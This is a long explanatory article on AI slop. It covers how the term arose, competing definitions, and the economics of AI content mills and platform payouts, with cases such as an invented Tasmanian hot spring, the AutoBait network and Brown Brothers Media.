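# The slop economy: AI-made content mills, who pays for them, and how much of the web they fill

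## What counts as AI slop

AI slop is low-quality material that people produce in bulk with generative AI, mainly to win attention, money or search rankings. It includes articles, images, songs and videos. Operations that publish it in volume are called content mills or content farms, and they get most of their income from advertisers and online platforms. People disagree about how much slop there is, who sees it and how much harm it does, partly because they apply the word to different things.

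A typical example is a list of the "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026", published in July 2025 on the website of Tasmania Tours, a small Australian travel business. It recommended Weldborough Hot Springs, a "tranquil haven" in the forests of northeast Tasmania. Weldborough is a former tin-mining village with a cold river and no hot springs. Saueurs (2026), in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, reported that the list also included a real thermal pool in the south of the island, and that 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to find the invented one. The owner of the village hotel told Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, that she was getting about five phone calls a day about the springs. The tour company's owner had hired an outside marketing firm that used AI.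 He said he normally checked each post, but this one went up while he was abroad. He wanted such pages because a small firm has to keep its site "refreshed and new" to compete with large ones.

### How the word spread

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes how users of the anonymous forum 4chan were using the word by 2010, and how it became an insult for lazily made films and other culture over the following decade. In *Word*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) traced the AI sense to a January 2024 *Rolling Stone* article.

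A post on X in spring 2024 helped popularise the word "slop" by complaining that every Google search now began with "a wall of LLM slop". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots.) The post was about the AI-written summaries that Google had started to place above some results, as One Man and His Blog's *An unstoppable tide of server-generated slop* (2024) explains. On 6 May another user, "deepfates", quoted the complaint and predicted that "slop" would become the name for unwanted AI output, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later the programmer and blogger Simon Willison argued in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024) that sharing unreviewed AI output with other people is rude and that the practice needed a name. He hoped a name would help people recognise the behaviour as bad, recalling in *Spam, junk … slop?* that before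 "spam" was in general use, this was not obvious to everyone about mass marketing messages.

Oxford considered "slop" for its 2024 word of the year but chose "brain rot". The Cambridge Dictionary added an AI-related sense of "slop" in June 2025, and Merriam-Webster's editors made it their word of the year that December. LinkedIn has since given its users a "Seems Like AI Slop" button, according to 404 Media's *AI Slop*.

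### What each definition tests

Merriam-Webster defines slop as low-quality digital content that people make with AI, "usually in quantity". That definition depends on a judgement of quality, and skilled readers judge quality differently. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, collected definitions from 19 people who work in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy, and turned them into a list of faults: irrelevance, padding, factual error, bias, repetition, incoherence and wrong tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, judged whether each text was slop overall, and afterwards marked the faulty passages. On the 55 texts that all three read, their verdicts showed little agreement beyond chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11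 between pairs of editors. Kappa runs low when one verdict is much rarer than the other, as it was here, but a measure that allows for this still reached only 0.21 at best.

The editors agreed much more on where the faults were than on whether a text was slop. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked in the articles overlapped with another's, and texts with more marked passages were more likely to be judged "slop". So the editors partly agreed on what low quality is, but they had no shared threshold for calling a text slop.

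*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) treats slop as a family of similar things with no sharp border and gives three typical features: it looks competent but has little substance, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and people can produce it for a mass audience. A writer on Bluesky, whom Willison quoted in March 2026, described slop as taking more human effort to consume than it took to produce. This definition counts the reader's effort, so it also covers chatbot output that a colleague passes on without reading, even though it isn't mass-produced.

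Other definitions depend on the maker's motive. Belshaw, in *A working definition of 'AI slop'*, requires low quality, generative AI and the purpose of "getting attention, generating income, or gaming algorithms". The purpose requirement separates a content mill from a hobbyist with an image generator. But Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, the record of an expert meeting at Columbia University, noted that intent is hard to discern at scale and found no consensus definition. The participants treated slop as a subset of what people make with AI, in the middle of a range from creative or productive uses to fraud and abuse imagery.

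Willison judges slop by whether anyone reviewed the material and whether the recipient asked for it, not by quality or money. He says explicitly that "not all AI-generated content is slop", and a person who reads a model's output, corrects it and signs it has not made slop. But he does not always require material to be both unreviewed and unrequested. When researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum, Willison called the result "grade A slop" while acknowledging that the researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them. He counted them as slop because nobody had asked for them or knew where they came from.

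None of these tests gives an advertiser a list of sites to avoid. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has a definition that works site by site. It classes a news or information website as an "AI content farm" when three conditions hold:

- AI produced a substantial portion of the content, according to detection software from the company Pangram Labs.
- The site does not clearly disclose this.
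- An average reader would assume from the presentation that human writers or journalists produced the content.

NewsGuard's analysts check the software's findings before adding a site to the list, which had 3,006 sites in March 2026. One of them, "News 24", falsely reported in October 2025 that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands ran beside the story. A site can meet the conditions for listing without publishing falsehoods or poor writing, but it must conceal machine authorship. A mill could therefore stay off the list by putting a clear notice on every page.

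### Four cases

The differences matter most for material that is neither plainly junk nor plainly good. A plumber might have a chatbot write a page about boiler repair and post it unread, and the text might be bland but happen to be accurate. An essayist might draft a piece with a model, check every claim, rewrite most of the sentences and sign it. A freelancer might write a list of celebrity "secrets" by hand for a site funded by advertising. A real example is a 60-second AI cartoon in which a ginger cat saves up for a ring and then loses his partner to a rich white cat. It had 186.5 million views when Li and Banks described it.

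| Case | Is it low quality? | Is it one of many? | Is the motive attention, income or rankings? | Is it unreviewed and unrequested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber's AI-written page | Arguable | No | Yes | Unreviewed, but the visitor was looking for a plumber |
| Edited AI-assisted essay | No | No | Not mainly | No |
| Human-written clickbait list | Yes | Yes | Yes | The writer knows what it says |
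| Popular AI cartoon | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Feeds push it; many viewers stay |

The plumber's page and the Tasmanian page were made in nearly the same way. In each case, a small business wanted to look active online and published text that no one there had read. The plumber's page turned out to be right, while the Tasmanian page sent people to a cold river. Only the Tasmanian page is slop if the term means poor-quality text, but both pages are slop if it means unreviewed text, since the plumber's page was right only by luck.

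Under most of the definitions, the essay is not slop. Some of the Reddit users whose posts Li and Banks analysed might still object, because they reject anything made by AI, however good. A whole site of such essays, published under human bylines with no notice of AI use, could also meet all three of NewsGuard's conditions if enough of the model's wording survived for the software to recognise it.

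The dictionaries disagree about the human-written clickbait list. Merriam-Webster's definition of slop requires AI, which excludes the list. Cambridge's includes it because it covers very low-quality internet content, "especially" when AI creates it. A reader who wants to avoid junk has little reason to care who wrote it, and Shaib and colleagues accept that human writing can read as slop. But the distinction matters to anyone asking what AI has changed, because the human-written list would exist without AI.

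The cartoon is the hardest of the four to classify. It has the visible faults that people associate with slop, such as human fingers on a cat, but its audience is so large that it is difficult to call it unwanted, even if automatic recommendation and perhaps bots account for some of the views. Li and Banks studied 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums and found people who loved such videos and others who had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times to get rid of them. Makers who combine AI with long hours of their own work rejected the label altogether. Kommers and colleagues argue that slop meets a demand for very specific content that would always be too expensive for people to make themselves. They point out that critics in the 1930s dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch, and that Rockwell now has a museum. Weedon and colleagues describe how fans of Italian Brainrot,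 a 2025 craze for absurd characters such as a ballerina with a cappuccino cup for a head, remixed it as a joke about AI slop.

"AI-made" and "slop" are therefore separate properties, and the first is easier to measure. Software can estimate whether a model wrote a text, but no software yet reproduces the editors' judgement of slop. When Shaib and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the guide the editors had used, it labelled 8% of the texts slop, while the editors labelled 34%, and its choices agreed with theirs no better than chance. This is why most large counts measure AI-made material. If slop must by definition be AI-made, an accurate count of that material sets an upper limit on the amount of slop, but it doesn't show how far below that limit the true amount lies.

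### Junk before AI

Cheap, unwanted material has followed each fall in the cost of publishing, starting with email spam. One more message costs the sender almost nothing, so a campaign can be profitable even if nearly everyone ignores it, while recipients and mail providers have to sort through the messages. Weedon and colleagues see the same imbalance in slop.

Content farms brought this approach to the web before AI could write. The best known in about 2010 was Demand Media, the Californian owner of the how-to site eHow. Its software matched popular search terms with the keywords that advertisers were paying for, according to WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*, and the matches became assignments. More than 10,000 freelancers produced about 4,000 articles and videos a day. Poynter, a journalism institute, explained that most publishers decide what to make and then try to sell enough advertising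 to cover it, whereas Demand Media started from what advertisers would pay and cut production costs to fit. Vator's *Demand Media's scientific approach to news* reported that writers received $15 to $20 a story. At those rates, 4,000 stories a day cost $60,000 to $80,000 in fees.

Google responded on 24 February 2011 by changing its ranking formula, an update later known as Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) described the targets as sites that add little value for users or copy from others, and said the change affected 11.8% of queries. Google named no companies, but the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) linked the change to Google's months-long fight with content farms such as eHow. Content mills still depend on a search engine or feed to bring them readers, and the company that runs it can still cut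 them off.

The money comes from advertising. As a free page loads, the site's software offers its ad spaces on an automated market, where advertisers' systems bid for them. The site's owner receives a fraction of a cent or a few cents for each winning ad. This is called programmatic advertising, and the buyer often does not choose the individual site. Publishers measure the proceeds as RPM, the revenue per thousand views. At an RPM of $5, a story that cost $15 to write needs 3,000 views to recover the fee, while one that cost a cent to generate needs two. Pages that no content farm could have afforded in 2010 now make a profit, at least on paper. Monthly ad requests on AI slop pages have risen accordingly, from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, according to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026).

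### Three kinds of share

An ad request records that a page loaded but doesn't establish that a person read it. Most claims about how much of the internet is AI-made have the same limitation, and "how much" can refer to three different fractions.

Suppose the web has 1,000 pages, 50 of them written by AI, and gains 200 more over the next year, 100 of them written by AI. The *flow share*, the AI-made part of what is newly published in a period, is 100 out of 200, or 50%. The *stock share*, the AI-made part of everything online at a given date, is 150 out of 1,200, or 12.5%. If 300 of the year's 10,000 page visits go to AI-made pages, the *consumption share*, the AI-made part of what people read, watch or hear, is 3%. A journalist could correctly report that AI wrote half of the year's new pages, even though 97% of visits went to pages written by people.

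AI content can also make up a larger share of what people watch than of what is uploaded. If a platform's recommendations favour AI cartoons, a few uploads can make up much of what people watch, and the ginger cat is a single upload.

There are three competing explanations for these quantities. The researchers Miklian and Hoelscher argue that slop is becoming the free tier of the internet, the part left to people who do not pay for something better. A second view is that mills publish enormous amounts that almost nobody sees, because search engines and feeds leave most of it out. Others think slop is the same kind of junk that content farms made before AI, and that AI has lowered the cost of making it far more than it has changed its effect on readers.

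## How a content mill makes pages and earns from them

A content mill needs a website that search engines trust, many articles, a steady flow of visitors and a way to make money from those visitors. AI has made the articles almost free but has lowered the cost of attracting visitors much less, so mills put money and effort into acquiring established websites.

### From web address to income

Search engines tend to favour sites with a long history and many links from elsewhere, so a mill can save years by taking over an existing address. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) collected the sites that Bing returned for 10,000 how-to queries in 2025, ran a detector on 15 pages from each, and classed 2,470 sites as machine-written. Two-thirds of these (1,669) already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023, when AI text was still rare on the web. About a third of the older addresses had been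 dormant or nearly empty. CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997 and later carried generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

Other sites kept their identity but changed how they made articles. For example, employeebenefitscenter.net used the same author name before and after ChatGPT appeared, but its later posts were more formulaic and about a fifth shorter. Machine-written sites also published faster. Among sites with a steady record in the archive, the typical machine-written one had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's launch as before it. The figure for the rest of these sites was 0.7.

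The writing can be fully automatic. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) of DoubleVerify, a company that advertisers use to check where their ads appear, described in *DV Exclusive* a network of more than 200 sites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs. They named it AutoBait. Its operators had left their production system readable in the sites' code. Given a title, the system generated a slideshow of short, alarming items, often about health, with images that imitated amateur phone photos. The articles often made little sense, and according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), their purpose was to show ads quickly rather than to win loyal readers.

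Mills often credit a page to an invented writer, which makes it look as though somebody is accountable for it. The practice is older than the current boom. An investigation by the news site Futurism, excerpted on downes.ca, described a training video from AdVon, a company that supplied product recommendations to publishers. The video shows a manager editing a list of the best yoga mats, credited to a *Sports Illustrated* writer who did not exist. The editing software lists the article's source as "AI", and the writer's portrait was for sale on a site of AI-generated headshots.

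Visitors come from search results, from recommendation feeds such as Google Discover, or from ads that the mill buys. The mill can earn money by showing them ads or by recommending products through affiliate links, which pay it a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. It can also earn money with almost no readers by selling links to other websites, whose owners want them because search engines treat a link as a sign of quality.

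### Where an advertiser's money goes

Suppose a hotel chain spends $1,000 on automated advertising in the open market. The chain, or its agency, tells a buying platform what kind of person it wants to reach and how much it will pay. When someone who fits that description opens a web page, a selling platform runs an auction for the site, and the buying platform bids. If it wins, the hotel's ad appears on the page, even though the chain didn't choose that website.

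The US Association of National Advertisers' *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) traces how such money is divided, using $160 million that 66 advertisers spent in the first quarter of 2026. Among the worse-performing half of advertisers, the buying platform's fees and data charges took $177 of every $1,000 and the selling platform took $118, which left $705 for the seller of the ad space. Among the better-performing half, the seller received $729. Advertisers pay agency fees on top of this. The typical open-market price was $3.58 per thousand ads across websites, apps and internet television. If that price includes the platforms' fees, the seller receives about $2.50 per thousand ads, or a quarter of a cent per ad.

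The chain could ask for a list of every site where its ads ran, but the list would be very long. Advertisers in the better half of ANA's group ran ads on about 33,000 sites and apps during the quarter, and those in the worse half on about 67,000. Most advertisers instead rely on automatic measures of quality, which check whether a real person loaded the page and whether the ad was visible on screen.

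AI slop does well on both checks. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an anti-fraud body in the advertising industry, examined the same benchmark programme's data with ANA and the technology firm Fiducia. TAG (2026) found that 0.05% of the traffic on slop pages was invalid, such as visits by bots, against 0.32% on clean pages. Ads on slop pages were also slightly more likely to be visible, at 77.2% against 74.9%. Advertisers paid more for slop, at $7.08 per thousand ads that met the quality standard, compared with $6.15 elsewhere. A page built from a template around its ad spaces can easily keep those ads in view. None of these measures tests whether the article is any good, so an advertiser who buys on them alone has no reason to avoid a mill and may even prefer one.

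Some operators also copy the credentials of legitimate sites. Many publishers post a public file called ads.txt, which lists the companies entitled to sell their ad space, and buying platforms check it to avoid impostors. Mediaweek's *DoubleVerify flags over 100 cases of ‘ads.txt’ abuse, warns industry* describes a network of more than 200 AI-generated sites with near-identical copies of such files, which made the sites look like ordinary publishers to the buying platforms. The sites' names also imitated well-known broadcasters, such as "nbcsportz" for NBC Sports and "cbsnewz" for CBS News.

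Ads for well-known brands therefore appear on sites that the brands' marketing departments have probably never seen. NewsGuard had earlier found ads from 141 major brands on AI content farms within two months. Exposure varies widely, and in TAG's data slop sites received 0.11% of one advertiser's spending and 13.84% of another's. Almost no ads on known publishers' sites ran on slop, compared with one in 27 on unknown domains. The share was higher, at 4% to 8%, on smaller ad exchanges and those that specialise in ads styled like articles.

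### How few views a page needs

At a quarter of a cent per ad, a page with two paid ads earns half a cent per view, or $5 per thousand views (its RPM), and a page with four earns $10. The number of views an article needs to cover its cost depends mostly on how the article was made.

| How the article is made | Cost per article | Views needed at $5 RPM | Views needed at $10 RPM |
|---|---|---|---|
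| Staff reporter, 2 stories a day | $130 | 26,000 | 13,000 |
| Content-farm freelancer, about 2010 | $15 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| AI-assisted writer, 50 stories a day | $5.20 | 1,040 | 520 |
| AutoBait slideshow, 56 slides | $2.24 | 448 slide views | 224 slide views |
| Text-only AI article | $0.01 | 2 | 1 |

The freelancer's fee is what Demand Media paid. The two salaried rows assume a writer who costs $60,000 a year and works 230 days, and the one-cent article is also an assumption. The pace of 50 stories a day is based on the business news site Quartz. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reported that a single writer was producing most of the site at more than that rate.

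AutoBait's exposed code used an image generator that charged 4 cents a slide, so the images for its longest articles, which had 56 slides, cost $2.24. If two ads are sold on each slide, eight readers who click through to the end bring in enough to pay for the whole article. Nagornov and colleagues found room for eight ads on each slide, with new ones loading every few seconds. If all eight spaces sold just once per slide, two such readers would be enough.

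The low cost matters even more across a whole site than for one article. A thousand one-cent articles cost $10 and need 2,000 views in total to break even at an RPM of $5, so one article with 2,000 views can cover the cost of 999 that nobody opens. A thousand stories by the staff reporter cost $130,000 and need 26 million views. The reporter's editor has to choose subjects carefully, while the mill can publish on every subject and see which pages the search engines pick up. A profitable mill may therefore have an enormous number of pages and very few readers per page.

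The table leaves out several costs, including hosting, software, the people who run the site and the price of the web address. It also leaves out the cost of attracting visitors, which can be the largest. Suppose a mill buys ads that bring in readers at 3 cents each, and each reader looks at eight pages worth half a cent apiece. The mill earns 4 cents per reader and keeps 1 cent after paying for the ads. Cheaper text would make almost no difference to that profit. The mill can raise it by getting each reader to load more pages or by fitting more ads on each page, which helps explain why slideshows are so common.

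Such a business may be small. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* covers networks that lure visitors with ads for AI companions and send them to paid search results and AI-written pages full of ads. (MFA means "made for advertising", the industry's term for sites that exist mainly to show ads.) The networks drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026. DoubleVerify estimated that one of them could take in a few hundred thousand dollars a year at most. That is a good income for a few people with almost no production costs, but it would cover the salaries of only a handful of reporters.

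The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the reporter, because a publication that people trust can earn money in ways that a mill usually can't. Readers may subscribe, donate or come back every day, and better advertising services may accept the site. A mill has to make its money from people who visit once, so it needs a very large number of them. One company got them by buying publications that readers and Google already knew.

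### Brown Brothers Media

Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, started Brown Brothers Media in 2020. Its registered address is in Singapore, but the brothers set up in Vietnam, where living costs and wages were low, according to AV Club's *Read This*. At first they ran mostly their own websites, such as Hack Spirit, Ideapod and Global English Editing, which covered relationships, self-improvement and English usage. Freelancers in Vietnam, the Philippines and elsewhere in Southeast Asia wrote much of the material cheaply.

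Former insiders say in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) that Brown Brothers Media dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. A few months later, Justin Brown warned in a YouTube video that AI would take writers' jobs, but did not mention the dismissals. The company bought more websites as it automated more of its writing, according to *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which lists titles ranging from established news sites to hobbyists' blogs.

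The purchases included *VegOut*, a magazine about plant-based food, *Space Daily*, and *Silicon Canals*, a Dutch site that had covered European start-ups since 2014. Brown Brothers Media called the *Silicon Canals* purchase a "six-figure, asset-based deal" and said the site would keep its editorial focus and its editor-in-chief. At $5 in revenue per thousand page views, a price of $100,000 takes 20 million page views to recover, and a price near $1 million takes almost 200 million. Thousands of cheap articles could together earn that back if Google kept treating the site as the publication it used to be.

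Brown Brothers then filled the sites with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month across the network by Futurism's count. Harrison Dupré and Christian reported that the articles contained plagiarism, fabricated reporting and first-hand accounts of things that never happened, and ran under the names of journalists and experts who did not exist. The company admitted, to varying degrees, that it used AI to assist its writing, but Futurism concluded that AI had generated much of the material entirely. Maggie Ortlieb, who founded *VegOut* and ran it for about ten years, said the buyers had "turned it into just another AI-written content website".

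The owners described the business differently. "We do not buy sites to strip them for parts," Justin Brown wrote in a company announcement, *Expanding Our Network*. He said the company looked for publications with loyal readers and invested in their editorial quality. By then it had more than 25 staff, including editors, writers, designers and developers. Even if all 25 had been writers, each would have had to produce 200 articles a month to reach 5,000.

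In 2025 Brown Brothers Media claimed over 50 million page views a month and credited Google Discover and search for its reach. That would be more than the US public broadcaster NPR and nearly as many as *The Washington Post*, according to AV Club's account of the investigation. Outsiders cannot confirm the number without the company's internal data. The company also claimed more than 40 million readers a month. If both figures are roughly right and cover similar periods, the average reader opened little more than one page, which would suggest little loyalty.

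The company does not give its revenue in any of these statements, but the claimed traffic allows a rough estimate. At an RPM of $5, 50 million page views a month would bring in $250,000, or $3 million a year. At the staff reporter's rate in the table, 5,000 stories a month would cost $650,000, so revenue from that traffic could not have covered human reporting at that volume.

Most of the traffic appeared to come from Google. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes the network's articles at the top of the "For You" page in Google News, which recommends stories to each reader. The sites often ran many slight variations of one story under long, emotional headlines, which took up places that might have gone to original reporting.

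When Futurism began asking questions, the company deleted large amounts of content. Google gave the reporters only a general comment and did not seem to take lasting action. Futurism published its investigation on 17 September 2026, and by 30 September the company had stopped publishing across the network, at least temporarily. Its sites had also disappeared from Google News. A search for their exact names found only their social media accounts, mentions elsewhere or unrelated businesses, according to Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek account.

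The timing suggests that Google removed the sites because of the publicity, although it may already have been considering it. It is also unclear whether the company running the sites stopped because it had lost its visitors or because of the exposure itself. In either case, the company claimed tens of millions of readers but had no large source of them other than Google.

### Who owns machine-written sites and how they earn

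Brown Brothers Media is one company that journalists chose to investigate. The researchers He and Govindan looked more broadly, comparing how 10,070 machine-written sites and 13,851 other sites made money. They found the sites through the public archive Common Crawl and Bing searches, then checked up to three live pages on each for ads, affiliate links and other commercial software. They also had a language model sort the sites into categories.

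In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, against 59.9% of the rest. These include the sites of plumbers, heating contractors and clinics that want to win customers. Such service businesses were the largest category, at about 36% of machine-written sites. Publishers and affiliate sites, the two categories that most resemble content mills, together made up about 39%. Much of the gap between machine-written sites and the rest exists because people are less likely to use AI to write a whole personal or organisational site. Such sites were 2% of the machine-written group and 20% of the rest.

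The gap disappeared in the Bing sample, where machine-written and other sites were about equally likely to have a financial incentive. One possible reason is that people who publish how-to advice tend to want something from their visitors, whether a person or a machine writes it. A profit motive is common among machine-written sites, but it does not distinguish them from the rest of the commercial web.

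The kind of income distinguishes them better:

| What the site uses | Machine-written sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google AdSense | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Ezoic | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Selective or higher-paying ad services | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Subscription or donation links | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Newsletter and audience-building tools | 2.3% | 7.1% |

Machine-written sites were more likely than other sites to use AdSense and Ezoic, which small sites can join fairly easily. They were less likely to use services such as Raptive and Mediavine, which pay better or accept only sites of a certain quality, and about a third as likely to ask readers to subscribe, donate or sign up. The last two differences held within every category of site, so the smaller share of personal blogs among machine-written sites does not fully explain them. The owners mostly seem to want money from a single visit, as the AutoBait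 operators did.

The researchers found no ads or affiliate links on 1,506 of the machine-written publishing sites, about half the total. Some looked like hobby blogs, on subjects such as gemstones or birds, while others seemed to be new, abandoned or paid for in some hidden way. Low costs make it easy to start a mill and to leave a failed one online.

Ownership is harder to establish, because the sites rarely name their real owner. He and Govindan used payment details, since two sites with the same AdSense account number send their advertising income to the same payee. Of the machine-written sites with an AdSense number, 17.3% shared it with another site in the sample, compared with 8.8% of other sites with a number. The true proportions are probably higher, because a sample will usually miss some of an owner's sites and an owner can open more than one account.

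The largest group consisted of 18 sites on a single account, covering recipes, the home and lifestyle. Each site focused on a narrow keyword, such as eggs, and credited every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, and more than 290,000 in total. At one cent each, the posts would have cost $2,900, which the owner would recover with an average of two views per post. At Demand Media's lowest rate, they would have cost $4.35 million.

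Another group of 32 sites carried no ads or affiliate links and earned nothing from its visitors. The sites shared a design and underlying code, and each had generic articles on a subject such as jewellery or science. All of them linked to websites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings. The articles were there to make the links look natural to a search engine's ranking software. A count of ads would miss these sites completely, and a count of visitors would miss them almost completely.

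### How large the business is

NewsGuard's list of AI content farms more than doubled within a year to 3,006 sites, and by March 2026 it was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Growth must have sped up recently, because even 3,006 new sites in a year would average only about 250 a month. Mills may have been multiplying faster, or NewsGuard may have been finding them faster with the detection system it launched that month. Not all the sites are commercial. NewsGuard linked 358 of them, about one in eight, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

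The total also depends heavily on where people look, and none of these counts is complete. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, wrote about an investigator who had identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. TAG's analysis covered 11,552 slop domains of all kinds, most of them on subjects that older content farms favoured, such as parenting, travel, recipes, hairstyles and personal finance.

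DoubleVerify counts ad requests on slop pages, which reached 834 million a month by September 2026, about four and a half times January's number. It also told Flynn and Fischer that there were more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year before, with four times the traffic. The average slop site was therefore getting less traffic than a year earlier.

NewsGuard and Pangram license their list to advertisers and to buying platforms such as The Trade Desk, which can use it to avoid the sites on it. DoubleVerify sells a filter called AI SlopStopper, and TAG certifies companies in the advertising business. Each gains customers if advertisers worry about slop. Their counts may still be right, but they have more reason to look for growth than for signs that the problem is small.

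Still, 834 million requests is not a large number in online advertising. The 66 companies in ANA's benchmark alone bought 20.9 billion ads in the first quarter of 2026, or about 7 billion a month. In September, slop pages offered about one ad space for every eight ads those companies had bought in an average month that quarter. A request is only an offer, and some spaces go unsold. If every request had led to the sale of one ad at a quarter of a cent, the owners of all the slop pages DoubleVerify counted would have shared about $2.1 million that month, compared with the $53 million a month that the 66 advertisers were spending.

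TAG measured spending directly and found that 1.3% to 2.4% of automated ad spending on the open web went to ads on slop pages. The lower figure comes from examining individual pages, with people checking those that software had flagged. The higher figure comes from classifying whole domains, which can count acceptable pages on a bad site as slop. Both figures measure spending before the platforms take their fees.

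Part of that money would have gone to poor sites anyway. TAG reported that 88% of the slop also counted as made-for-advertising, a category that advertisers were already trying to avoid before generative AI. This overlap is hard to reconcile with ANA's figure of 1.1% for all made-for-advertising spending, because 88% of the higher slop estimate would be 2.1%. The two counts probably use different lists of sites. But both counts show that slop takes a small share of open-web ad spending, and TAG believes that most slop appears on social media platforms and is growing fastest there.

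## How social, video and music platforms pay for synthetic content

Facebook, YouTube and TikTok store a creator's posts, choose who sees them, sell the advertising around them and pay the creator part of the proceeds. The creator therefore doesn't need a website or visitors from Google. Accounts are free, so the main cost is producing the content, which AI has made cheap.

Few platforms refuse outright to pay for AI-made material. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) compared platforms' rules and found that only Medium, Pixiv and Reddit explicitly barred users from earning money with any AI-generated content. Snapchat had a rule against paying for "formulaic or unoriginal template-based content" but dropped it in April 2026, according to *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content* (Duong, 2026).

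### Facebook: from likes to qualified views

In 2024 Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images, according to *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024), published by the news site 404 Media. They learned the method from YouTube influencers and guides sold on the messaging app Telegram. In one Hindi lesson, an instructor named Gyan Abhishek scrolled through a page with 112,000 followers that posted AI images of starving children and natural disasters. He stopped at a picture of insects eating a skeletal old man and said that Indian viewers were emotional and would like and share it, which would earn the page Facebook's "performance bonus" for popular posts.

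Abhishek said the bonus was $100 for 1,000 likes, and that a picture with 700 likes "must have earned $100". At that rate, it would have earned $70. He was promoting the method, so his figures are weak evidence of what Facebook paid.

Facebook has since replaced the bonus with Content Monetization, a programme that Fortune (2025) reported would also replace two advertising schemes. Meta's *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* (2026) explains that pay now depends on "qualified views", which exclude repeat views and those under five seconds. Likes and comments still help because they can bring a post a larger audience. The rate varies with the viewer's region, and creators need an invitation to join. Photos and text can still earn money. Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, and about 40% of it went to formats other than Reels, its short videos.

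Meta also tells creators that original work earns more. Accounts that mainly post unoriginal material can lose their income, according to Brand Spur's *Rewarding Original Creators On Facebook* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement. Meta's examples of unoriginal work include adding a border or captions to an existing video or changing its speed. A newly generated picture of a starving man fits none of these examples, so the rule seems better suited to stopping copies than slop.

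Payment does not reliably depend on accuracy either. *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) described a Philippine page called "PH News Now", which appeared on 21 April 2026. Within two weeks it had posted six clips, twice each, in which an AI-generated newsreader offered parents a nonexistent grant of up to 10,000 pesos for school supplies. The clips drew more than 1.5 million views. The fact-checking organisation VERA Files found at least five other pages that had repeatedly spread falsehoods while Meta listed them as eligible for payment. Two had been eligible since 2019, before generative AI was in wide use.

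### YouTube and TikTok

YouTube shares its revenue with more than 3 million creators. It puts 30% of net revenue from Premium subscriptions into a pool, which it divides according to what subscribers watch. Creators receive 55% of the money allotted to their long videos and 45% of the money allotted to their Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos. YouTube also pools advertising revenue from Shorts, because the ads run between videos and don't belong to any one of them. According to *YouTube excludes Image Posts as revenue source for Shorts creators* (Naidu, 2026), YouTube adds up this revenue each month and deducts the cost of music licences before sharing the rest.

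TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for popular videos. Li and Banks report that joining it in August 2026 required 100,000 views within 30 days, which one successful video can supply. In February 2027, YouTube will raise its requirement for a channel to share in Shorts revenue to 10 million Shorts views in 90 days, or about 111,000 a day. YouTube has also tightened its payment rules for repetitive AI videos, but it doesn't ban such videos.

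Entry requirements make established accounts valuable, much as search rankings make old web addresses valuable to content mills. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) examined YouTube channels that had changed their identity, including some advertised on Fameswap, a marketplace for accounts. It estimated that about one channel in 400 was repurposed in the first three months of 2025, and that channels that used AI were more likely to be repurposed.

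### Why makers post so much

Recommendation systems typically show a new video to a small audience first, then to more people if the first viewers keep watching. Makers can't be sure which videos will succeed, but they can improve their chances by making more. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) repeats 404 Media's description of this tactic as a "brute force" attack on the algorithm.

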